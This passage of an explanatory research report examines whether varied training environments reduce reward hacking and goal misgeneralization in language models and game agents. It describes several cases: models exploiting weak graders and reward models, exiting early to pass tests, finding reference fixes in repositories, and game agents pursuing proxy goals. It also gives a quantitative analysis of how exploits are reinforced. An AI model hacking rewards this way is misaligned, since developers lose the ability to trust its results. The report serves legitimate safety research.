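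The fixed-budget experiments in the table cover puzzles, coding problems and harnesses, but none varies the number of stateful agent environments, such as simulated shops or offices. Developers now spend heavily on these environments, and the evidence for them comes from the two comparisons with looser controls. All of the results in the table measure task success, so they do not show whether variety changes a model's goals or reduces reward hacking.

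### What is known for frontier models?

The largest model in these experiments has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Frontier models are far larger and have had much more training, and none of these experiments repeats a controlled comparison at that scale. Developers' benchmark results can't isolate the effect of environment variety, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in its data, computing budget and starting point as well as its environment mix.

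The trend with size is unclear even among small models. In the harness experiments, the benefit of variety with GRPO fell from 9.2 points at 4B to 5.5 points at 30B. With PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, the benefit grew from 3.0 to 5.6 points. Interference was worse in Lin and colleagues' 30B model than in their 8B model, but the two also differed in how capable they were before training.

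NVIDIA used specialist models to teach Nemotron 3 Ultra, which suggests that dilution is still a practical problem in larger training runs. A model taught this way can learn from a broad collection of environments without practicing in all of them during a single reinforcement learning run, but NVIDIA's approach does not show how much that breadth improved performance on unfamiliar tasks.

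## What do developers claim about variety and reward hacking?

Developers claim that training in many environments improves general ability, makes training more stable, and reduces reward hacking. NVIDIA made all three claims in December 2025 in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, a white paper on a family of open models. The company wrote that training on all tasks simultaneously was "more stable, less prone to reward hacking and overall better" than its earlier approach of training in stages. NVIDIA published benchmark scores with this statement but no count of hacks under either approach, so readers cannot check the claim about reward hacking.

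### What NVIDIA published with the claim

The white paper's curves show benchmark scores rising steadily while Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model in the family, trained on all its environments together. The paper has no comparable curves for staged training. NVIDIA had not yet released the two larger models, Super and Ultra.

Rising benchmark scores are weak evidence against reward hacking. They make it unlikely that a model has learned little except how to fool its graders, because its benchmark scores would then stall while its training reward rose. A moderate amount of hacking could still go unnoticed. Suppose a model solves 60% of its training tasks at first. After training it passes 80%, solving 70% and fooling the grader on another 10%. Its score on an equally hard benchmark with a grader it can't fool would rise from 60% to 70%, even though one in eight of its training passes is now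 a hack.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on the small model, says the mix had about 350,000 tasks, including 135,000 multiple-choice questions, 121,000 math problems, 49,000 instruction-following tasks and 22,000 coding problems. Only about 1,700 tasks involved an agent using tools, in a simulated workplace or a simulated bank. NVIDIA fixed each domain's share of every batch, so these counts don't show how much training each domain received.

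According to NVIDIA's report, training on all environments at once gave stable gains on all benchmarks, while training in a single environment often caused "un-recoverable degradation" on other benchmarks. The comparisons NVIDIA plotted for this stage tested other choices. One compared an easy-to-hard curriculum against random sampling, with the same domain shares in both. Another compared reinforcement learning against longer supervised training.

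One of Nano's environments also shows that a broad mix can include a weak grader. The model has to summarize a document in a specified data format, and it earns the reward if the output fits the format exactly. For simplicity, NVIDIA did not reward the content, so a summary with the right fields and false information would earn as much as an accurate one.

The white paper compares simultaneous training with staged training, which can include just as many environments, one after another. Its claim, if right, supports mixing environments together, but not necessarily adding more of them. The comparison was also uncontrolled. NVIDIA describes Nano as its first effort to scale up reinforcement learning after pretraining, so Nano differed from earlier models in more than the order of its training.

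NVIDIA also kept some separate training stages. Nano trained on the full mix, then on human preferences, then on the full mix again. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a separate stage for complete software engineering tasks, because their slow rollouts would have delayed the rest of the mix. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, Super's main mixed stage also ran as three sub-stages with different blends of data.

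### Why a broad mix might discourage exploits

The best argument that varied environments reduce reward hacking is that a trick usually exploits a flaw in one grader, while real skill earns reward in every environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly states that agents trained on a single type of environment tend to overfit its reward structure.

Suppose the grader for the calendar library accepts any program that exits with a code signaling success. A model that always exits early with that code passes every calendar task, while a model that tries to fix the bugs passes 40%. If the calendar library is the only environment, training favors exiting early. If the library is instead one of 20 environments with equal shares, and exiting early fails in the other 19, the trick passes only 5% of tasks on average. Training then favors honest work, provided it still passes 40% of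 tasks across the mix.

This works only if few environments share the flaw. If the trick passed in ten of the 20, it would earn 50% and beat honest work again. It also works only if the model follows one habit everywhere. A model that recognizes the calendar tasks could exit early there and work honestly on everything else.

Environments in real training mixes can share flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training organizations of agents with collective rewards, reports that one public set of coding environments exposed the published fix in the repository's history, and that another left reference solutions on a separate branch inside the sandbox. A model that learned to search version control for answers could have earned rewards in both.

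Graders can overlap even more than this. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* described a specialist model trained on 90% science, 5% math and 5% competitive coding tasks. A single language model judged answers to the science and math tasks, which made up 95% of the total.

### Claims about general ability

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, published more direct evidence on general ability than NVIDIA did. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company called a diverse set of tasks "crucial for enhancing model robustness". It used an agent to build 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, such as planning a three-day trip under budget rules that depend on the hotel's price. The company kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. These synthetic tasks made up about 5% of the 85,267 agent tasks in the report. The others involved web search, software repositories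 and code notebooks.

To test the synthetic tasks, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on these tasks alone to a version of V3.2 that had only supervised training. The model's scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. Reinforcement learning in only search and code environments, which DeepSeek used for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, did not improve scores on these benchmarks.

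This is good evidence that search and code training alone isn't enough for general tool use. It is weaker evidence that variety helps, because the two models trained on different kinds of environments as well as different numbers of them. The synthetic tasks also resemble the benchmarks more closely, since both require the model to call sets of specialized tools. A cleaner test would keep the number of tasks at 4,417 but draw them from only a few of the synthetic environments. The published comparison measures task success but doesn't count reward hacks.

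NVIDIA made a similar claim about harnesses. While training Super on software tasks, it varied the tools and prompts to match those of two coding products, Claude Code and Codex. It wrote that this improved generalization and performance across all its target harnesses. But the training imitated some of those targets, so they were not held out.

Developers sometimes deliberately make training resemble a test. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a financial research environment that NVIDIA built to target the skills one outside benchmark measures. The team checked the environment's questions against the benchmark's categories, filled the gaps, and used the same tools in training and evaluation. This is a sensible way to build a financial assistant, but a higher score on that benchmark would not be evidence that training on a broad mix of environments prepares a model for new kinds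 of work.

Narrow training can also improve abilities outside its focus. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a specialist model that received supervised training on science, math and code, then reinforcement learning focused on subjects such as the humanities and sociology. NVIDIA reported significant improvements in all domains, including those the reinforcement learning did not focus on. This is evidence against a general rule that narrow training damages other abilities, although the earlier supervised training may have protected them.

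### Claims about stability

In these reports, "stable" mostly means that a model keeps its existing skills while it learns new ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* contrasts the "stable gains" of joint training with "severe regressions on other benchmarks" after training in a single environment. NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, a documentation page for Nano, likewise reports that joint training brings gains "without co-reward degradation". DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, and wrote that this avoided the forgetting common in multi-stage training.

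Another team at NVIDIA reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month as the white paper. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on human preferences, instruction following, math, competitive coding and software engineering, one domain at a time. They found that later stages rarely lowered scores in earlier domains and sometimes raised them.

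The developers' published data support their claim fairly well, because they tested the models after every stage. After the full sequence, the 14B model scored 11.5 percentage points higher on LiveCodeBench v6 than it had after supervised training, and 17.4 points higher on IFBench, a test of instruction following. It also improved on every other benchmark for which they reported a change. Xi and colleagues found only a small average loss when they trained agents in two environments one after the other, which is consistent with the claim.

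*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) takes a position between the two. It reports that the order of training stages matters. Instruction-following training can make a model worse at matching human preferences, so the developers put it first and used later stages to correct this. They then trained on science questions, tool use and structured output together, in shares of 55%, 30% and 15%, and saw no decline on their benchmarks. But the paper also reports that careful ordering does not fully prevent skills from drifting as the number of environments grows.

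The disagreement is partly about engineering. Wang and colleagues separated math from coding because a program can check a math answer far faster than it can run code, and a mixed batch has to wait for the slowest check. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* combines three domains partly because their answers have similar lengths and take similar times to check. A developer's choice between mixing and staging may therefore depend as much on using hardware efficiently as on any view about what the model learns.

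By mid-2026, both NVIDIA and DeepSeek were using specialists heavily. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain and then combining them through *on-policy distillation*, in which a single student model writes its own answers and the relevant expert's probabilities for each token guide the student's updates. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on a broad mix for 120 steps and then branched off specialists. The specialist for agent work trained only on terminal, software engineering and search tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), on a model for local use, also describes several separate stages of reinforcement learning. Training in a simulated tool server raised the model's score on half of the MCP-Atlas benchmark from about 48 to 56.

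Each of these specialists trains on a narrower set of graders, so they would be less protected against reward hacking if mixing environments were the main protection. NVIDIA's reports describe other protections for them.

### What developers do when they find hacking

NVIDIA tried to remove opportunities for its software specialist model to cheat. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes deleting later commits from each repository, as other builders do, and blocking downloads from GitHub.

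In the same report, published six months after the white paper, NVIDIA wrote that as its models became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model during training on human preferences. This happened especially when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the model being trained. Reward models that reason before scoring helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a larger one from Ultra. For its instruction-following specialist, the team added human-preference data to avoid "overfitting to training environments". This comes close to the idea that a second kind of reward can limit exploitation of the first, although NVIDIA described it as a remedy for overfitting in general.

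Xiaomi also relied on direct countermeasures, even though it trained on thousands of environments. *MiMo-V2.6* reports a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments. The team added alignment data before reinforcement learning, then used a "hack agent" to search the environments for exploits. Whenever the agent found one, the team tightened the environment and ran the agent again, until it found none in any environment. The policy might still discover exploits that the hack agent had missed, so the team also audited rollouts throughout training.

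*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar check before training. Several agents attempt each new task, and a separate agent inspects the environment and their attempts for errors and ways to hack the reward. *Avalon-M1* reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a training run. The developers had audited the environments beforehand but wrote that "the real test came during training", when increasingly capable agents were trying to maximize reward. The run needed these repairs despite its variety of environments, and without a narrower run for comparison, there is no way to tell whether that variety reduced the number of exploits the agents learned.

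The Qwen team applied variety to its graders, combining two kinds on the same task. During training, its simulators exploited the language model that judged their output, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls "reward hacking through self-praise". The team based part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge's biases could not affect, and separated the predicted content from the rest of the output. An exploit then had to work on both graders, which fits the claim that variety reduces reward hacking better than adding more environments with the same judge would.

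### Who makes the hacking claim, and what would test it

The table lists the main statements about training on a mix and the evidence published with them.

| Report | Date | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | December 2025 | Joint training is better, more stable and less prone to hacking than staged training | Benchmark curves for one joint run |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | December 2025 | Joint training gives stable gains | Benchmark curves for the joint run |
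| *Nemotron 3 Super* | April 2026 | Joint training gives stable gains, and single environments cause regressions | Statement without scores for single environments |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Diverse tasks improve robustness, and joint training avoids forgetting | Synthetic tasks compared with search and code |
| Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | Training on one domain at a time rarely causes forgetting | Scores after each stage |
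| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | March 2026 | Mixing works for domains that don't conflict | Benchmark results |

NVIDIA is the only developer in the table that explicitly claims a reduction in reward hacking, and it does so in one sentence. None of the listed comparisons includes hack counts for both broad and narrow training. The statements come from only two companies, so they cannot show how common the belief is at other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

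To test directly whether variety affects reward hacking, a developer could train copies of the same model on a single environment, on many environments in sequence, and on those same environments mixed together. The developer would then examine a sample of passing rollouts from each run and report the share that used an exploit. Planting a few known flaws in the graders would help, because the count would then not depend entirely on reviewers noticing unfamiliar tricks.

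The test would also have to control for how much the model trains in each environment. Super's main stage used 256 tasks per step. If its 21 environments had equal shares, each would supply about 12 of those tasks, while a run on one environment alone would take all 256 from it. After the same number of steps, the model in the mixed run would have had about one twenty-first as many chances to find an exploit in that environment. It might hack less only because it had trained there less, and start to hack later if training continued. Comparing the two runs after the same number of rollouts in the flawed environment would separate this delay from any real benefit of variety.

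## What did randomized game levels show about learned goals?

The clearest experiments on how variety in training affects an agent's goals used simple video games, not language models. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers trained small neural networks from scratch on computer-generated levels, and could change one feature of the levels while keeping the rest fixed. The early experiments showed that agents need thousands of levels before they play well on new ones. Later experiments showed that agents trained on far more levels could still pursue the wrong goal.

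### How many levels does competence take?

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI built to test agents on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind monsters and other obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates each level from a random seed, which determines its length, height and obstacles.

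The team trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about 2 million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so agents with fewer levels replayed each one more often. The *generalization gap* is the difference between an agent's success on its training levels and on new ones. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a simple three-layer network and by a deeper one.

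| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 points. The deeper network's gap fell to 13 points with 1,000 levels and to less than 2 with 4,000. The simple network needed 16,000 levels to get below 2 points. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, the gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 levels and fell to 1 point with 64,000.

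In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets of levels did much worse on new levels, and agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. The team also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, a setup similar to that of older Atari benchmarks. In most games, these agents became competent at the first several levels but did very badly when the levels came in random order.

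Each agent in these experiments trained on a single game, so the researchers were adding task instances and not new environments.

### What happened when the coin moved?

CoinRun's generator varied the layout of each level but always put the coin at the end. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, reported the coin experiment described earlier. The agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, ten times as many levels as any Procgen game had needed to close the gap between training and test performance. In test levels with the coin in a random but reachable place, the agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

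An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so its success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that chose at random among three actions, all moving or jumping to the right, collected it in 55.5%. The researchers think the extra 3.6 percentage points could come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. Without the crude program for comparison, 59.1% could look like partial success at learning the intended goal. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) raises a similar concern about Procgen scores, calling it the "missing random floor".

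Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different training algorithm and a pool of nearly 100 million levels, a thousand times as many. They also made the coin invisible during testing, and the agent's average reward barely changed, which suggests that the agent was not relying on seeing the coin.

A little algebra shows why more levels did not help. Let $R_e(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ earns for collecting the coin in level $e$, and let $R'_e(\pi)$ be the reward it would earn for reaching the end. When the coin is always at the end, the two are equal in every training level, so for any number of levels $N$,

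$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{e_i}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R'_{e_i}(\pi)$$

An agent that seeks the coin and an equally skilled agent that seeks the end of the level therefore earn the same reward, however large $N$ is. The varied layouts forced the agent to learn to jump and avoid monsters, because no fixed sequence of moves would work in all of them. But they didn't determine which goal it learned, because the coin was at the end of every training level.

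When the reward favors neither goal, what the agent learns depends on which solutions the network and training algorithm tend to find first. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to run right because that is a very simple rule for choosing actions. They acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when nothing in training distinguished it from the end of the level. But they worry that complex, realistic tasks are also likely to contain proxies that match the reward throughout training and diverge from it later.

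### How much variation did it take to change the goal?

Koch and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and tested them all on levels where its position was always random. They counted how often each agent missed the coin and went to the end. This happened less often as the share of random placements rose. Most of the improvement came by 2%, where their plot shows roughly a third as many failures as at 0%.

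Two percent of 100,000 levels is only 2,000. Some of those would have had the coin near the end by chance, so even fewer clearly separated the two goals. A small number of informative levels therefore achieved what millions of ordinary levels had not in the work by Shah and colleagues.

The same plot shows that agents died or got stuck more often when training included randomly placed coins, so overall success rose by less than wrong-goal failures fell. This may be because reaching a coin on a ledge takes more skill than running right, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

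Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end, instead of how often it moved. In one version, they placed it at random 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, so about a third of the training levels still had it at the very end. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in new levels, including far outside the training range. The training levels only had to vary enough that running to the end stopped working reliably.

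*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search mazes for cheese, which is usually in one corner. Ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes could produce agents that headed for the corner instead of the cheese, and the paper proves that this can happen when mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. Training methods that seek out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though they sometimes failed too.

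Armstrong and colleagues tried using levels with a moved coin but no reward. A proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI compared images from 50 such levels with what the agent had seen in ordinary training, and produced two candidate goals, one matching the coin and the other the end of the level. An agent that pursued both collected the coin in 65.4% of test levels. When a person first indicated the intended goal by choosing between two images, the figure rose to 71.7%. The algorithm could identify the two possible goals from the new levels, but a person still had to say which one was right. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outside researchers cannot easily check why it worked.

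### Did the same thing happen in other games?

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent in randomly generated mazes, because the coin result could have been a quirk of a game in which the proxy was as simple as holding down one button. During training, a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to the corner, which took more than moving in one direction because every maze has different walls.

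In another maze, the reward was a yellow gem in a random place, so the agent could not succeed by learning to go to a fixed position. At test time, it had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went to the star. If the agent was meant to collect gems, it had learned the wrong goal, because training had varied the gem's location but never separated its color from its shape.

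An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that matches the reward only imperfectly. In a game about keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

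Shah and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied episode length. Their agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that each destroyed one monster. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

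The same paper describes an agent in a 3D world that had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed every episode. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the right order. When it was then given a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points, although it could observe the negative rewards. Training had varied the order of the spheres but not the reliability of the partner.

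### Did the agent represent the coin at all?

An agent might recognize the coin and ignore it, or it might not register the coin as a separate object. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues looked for evidence inside the CoinRun agent. The agent has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

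The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The actor carried on through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got there, as if its goal was to keep moving right. "Reach the end of the level" therefore only approximately describes the agent's goal.

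The paper proposes a formal test for whether a behavior like moving right is a goal or just a habit. The test compares how well a recorded path fits a policy pursuing some goal with how well it fits a simple device that reacts to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.067 for a path that wandered at random. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The test makes the distinction precise, but it doesn't settle how to classify the CoinRun agent.

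In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. An agent that asked whenever it was unsure which action to take mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, although it had never seen one there in training. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

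The researchers then trained two systems on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. One received the raw game image and requested help in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. The other received only features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. It requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, a sensible strategy for a system that cannot detect the coin.

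Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because an earlier layer of the network might still detect the coin, and the second system might have missed a faint signal. But the conclusion fits the critic's lack of response to the coin and the agent's nearly unchanged reward when the coin was invisible. If the conclusion is right, the agent headed for the end of the level without weighing it against the coin. Training had given it no reason to tell the two apart, so it may never have learned the concept it needed to pursue the intended goal.

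## When should variety remove a proxy goal?

Variety should remove a proxy goal when some training situations reward the intended goal more than the proxy and those situations carry enough weight in training. The CoinRun levels did not meet the first condition until researchers moved the coin. The goal of doing whatever the grader rewards is especially hard to remove this way because it earns full reward in every environment.

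### Situations that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the first condition for a *level*, one fully specified version of an environment, such as a maze with fixed walls and a fixed place for the cheese. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

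$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. If the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, unless the only route to the corner runs through the cheese.

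Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the same problem for a whole training setup. A setup has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution $\sigma$ in the training set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\Pi^*_U(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde U}(\sigma) \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

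They prove that if the setup is ambiguous in this sense, a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues $\tilde U$ elsewhere and does very badly by $U$. Adding any number of environments to $\mathcal{S}$ does not change this, as long as each new one leaves the two sets of optimal policies equal.

The proof assumes that agents are exactly optimal in training. A single training distribution in which pursuing the wrong goal lowers reward would be enough to rule that goal out for such an agent. Real training does not reach the optimum, so how often the wrong goal lowers reward also matters.

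### Average reward and worst-case regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is $C$-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, and that training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. After deployment, the share of distinguishing levels rises to $\beta$. The first theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers the case

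$$\alpha \leq \varepsilon$$

Some policy then counts as a success in training but pursues the proxy after deployment, where its true return is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training gets within 2% of the best average, the proxy policy meets that standard. If 90% of the levels are distinguishing after deployment and $C$ is 0.8, the same policy then loses more than 0.72 on average. The proof does not depend on the number of training levels.

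The theorem says only that such a policy exists among the acceptable ones, not that training will find it.

The second theorem concerns a different objective. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between its return and the best possible return in the same level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Under *minimax expected regret*, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels that maximizes the policy's regret, and the policy is trained to minimize that maximum. By the theorem, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value for this objective loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution of levels, including the one after deployment.

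The proof relies on the policy being able to observe which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have zero regret in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any mixture of them. A policy that pursues the proxy can no longer keep its regret low just because the levels where the proxy fails are rare, since the adversary can put all the weight on one of those levels.

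Both theorems use $\varepsilon$, but for different standards. Coming within 1% of the best average return is much easier than coming within 1% of the best return in the worst level an adversary can find. In the second theorem, the difficulty therefore shifts to finding bad levels, and a real adversary may not find them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can train in distinguishing levels once they identify them, and that the reward in those levels favors the true goal. The second assumption fails if a model can fool the grader, as it can with calendar tests that check only the year 2024. An adversary that measured regret by such a grader's score would look for tasks where honest work scores lower than the best exploit, and training on those tasks would push the model toward exploiting. So although minimax regret is a remedy for goal misgeneralization under a correct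 reward, it could make reward hacking worse.

### How rare is too rare?

To test the theorems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds in which they could set the share of distinguishing levels. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish that could also appear elsewhere. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game, with three keys and ten chests in ordinary levels and ten keys and three chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

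In the corner and key games, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, about 1% was enough, and training for much longer helped only slightly. In the earlier CoinRun experiment, 2% removed most of the wrong-goal failures. These thresholds differ by a factor of ten among similar-looking small games, so none of them is a safe figure for a language model's environment mix.

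The team compared random sampling with two adversarial methods. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and checks whether the agent does badly on the edited versions. When 1% of levels in the corner game were distinguishing levels, every adversarial version produced agents that avoided the proxy goal, while random sampling did not.

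The strongest version combined ACCEL with a program that solved each maze to calculate the exact regret. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

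Without the solver, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the key game. It had to estimate the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so agents rarely did well in them by chance. The estimate therefore stayed too low, and ACCEL underestimated the regret.

Many software tasks for language models would avoid this problem because the maintainers' fix shows that a score of 1 is possible, so the regret is just the model's failure rate. But a model can fail either because the task is too hard or because the model is pursuing the wrong goal. A search for high regret would return both kinds of task, and someone would have to tell them apart.

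### An exploit that works in some environments

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how flawed graders change the calculation. Suppose that a share $f$ of the environments in a mix, all with equal training, accepts some exploit every time, and that honest work succeeds at rate $s$ everywhere. An honest policy earns $s$ on average. A policy that exploits wherever it can and works honestly elsewhere earns $f + (1-f)s$, so its gain is

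$$f + (1-f)s - s = f(1-s)$$

With $s = 0.6$, the gain is 0.04 if a tenth of the environments are exploitable and 0.004 if a hundredth are.

| Environments in the mix | Exploitable | Share $f$ | Gain from exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The gain from pursuing a proxy goal depends on the share of environments that are flawed, not on the total number. If a developer goes from ten environments to a thousand from the same supplier, with the same rate of flaws, the incentive to pursue the proxy goal stays the same. Adding only sound environments reduces that incentive.

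The gain stays above zero as long as any flaw remains, because this policy detects where the exploit works and uses it only there, so it loses no reward in the sound environments.

When $f$ is very small, the reasoning of the first theorem favors the developer, because an honest policy's average reward is within 0.004 of the exploiting policy's. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum could well leave the model honest. But the optimizer compares attempts at one task, not the average rewards of whole policies.

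In a group of eight attempts where only the exploit succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of

$$A = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65$$

All eight attempts are at the same task, so this figure doesn't depend on how many environments are in the mix. Breadth changes how often the update occurs but doesn't change its size. With 256 tasks per training step, about 26 would come from exploitable environments at $f = 0.1$, and two or three at $f = 0.01$.

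If honest work succeeds 60% of the time, about four of the other seven attempts will also pass, and the exploit's advantage falls to about 0.77. The push toward exploiting is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't yet do honestly.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* combines frequency and size in one formula. If a behavior appears in a fraction $\pi$ of rollouts and has a mean advantage $\bar A$, each batch raises its log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favors it, by

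$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar A$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose the exploit appears in one of every eight attempts at exploitable hard tasks and nowhere else. The product $\pi \bar A$ is then about 0.033 at $f = 0.1$ and 0.0033 at $f = 0.01$. The rarer exploit needs about ten times as many batches for the same initial push. Breadth gained by adding sound environments thus buys time, and the exploit can still take over in a long run unless some other update works against it.

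*Beam* also reports that predictions of how alignment-relevant behaviors would change during reinforcement learning were more accurate when they combined each behavior's selective advantage under the reward with how common it already was after supervised training. An exploit that the model never tries has $\pi = 0$, so training does not reinforce it, however much reward it would earn.

### A goal that fits every grader

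Every environment has a grader, so every environment rewards the rule "do what the grader rewards". Adding tasks cannot separate this rule from the intended goal the way moving the coin separates getting the coin from reaching the end of the level. The rule and the intended goal lead to the same action when the grader is right, and where they differ because the grader is wrong, the grader rewards following the rule.

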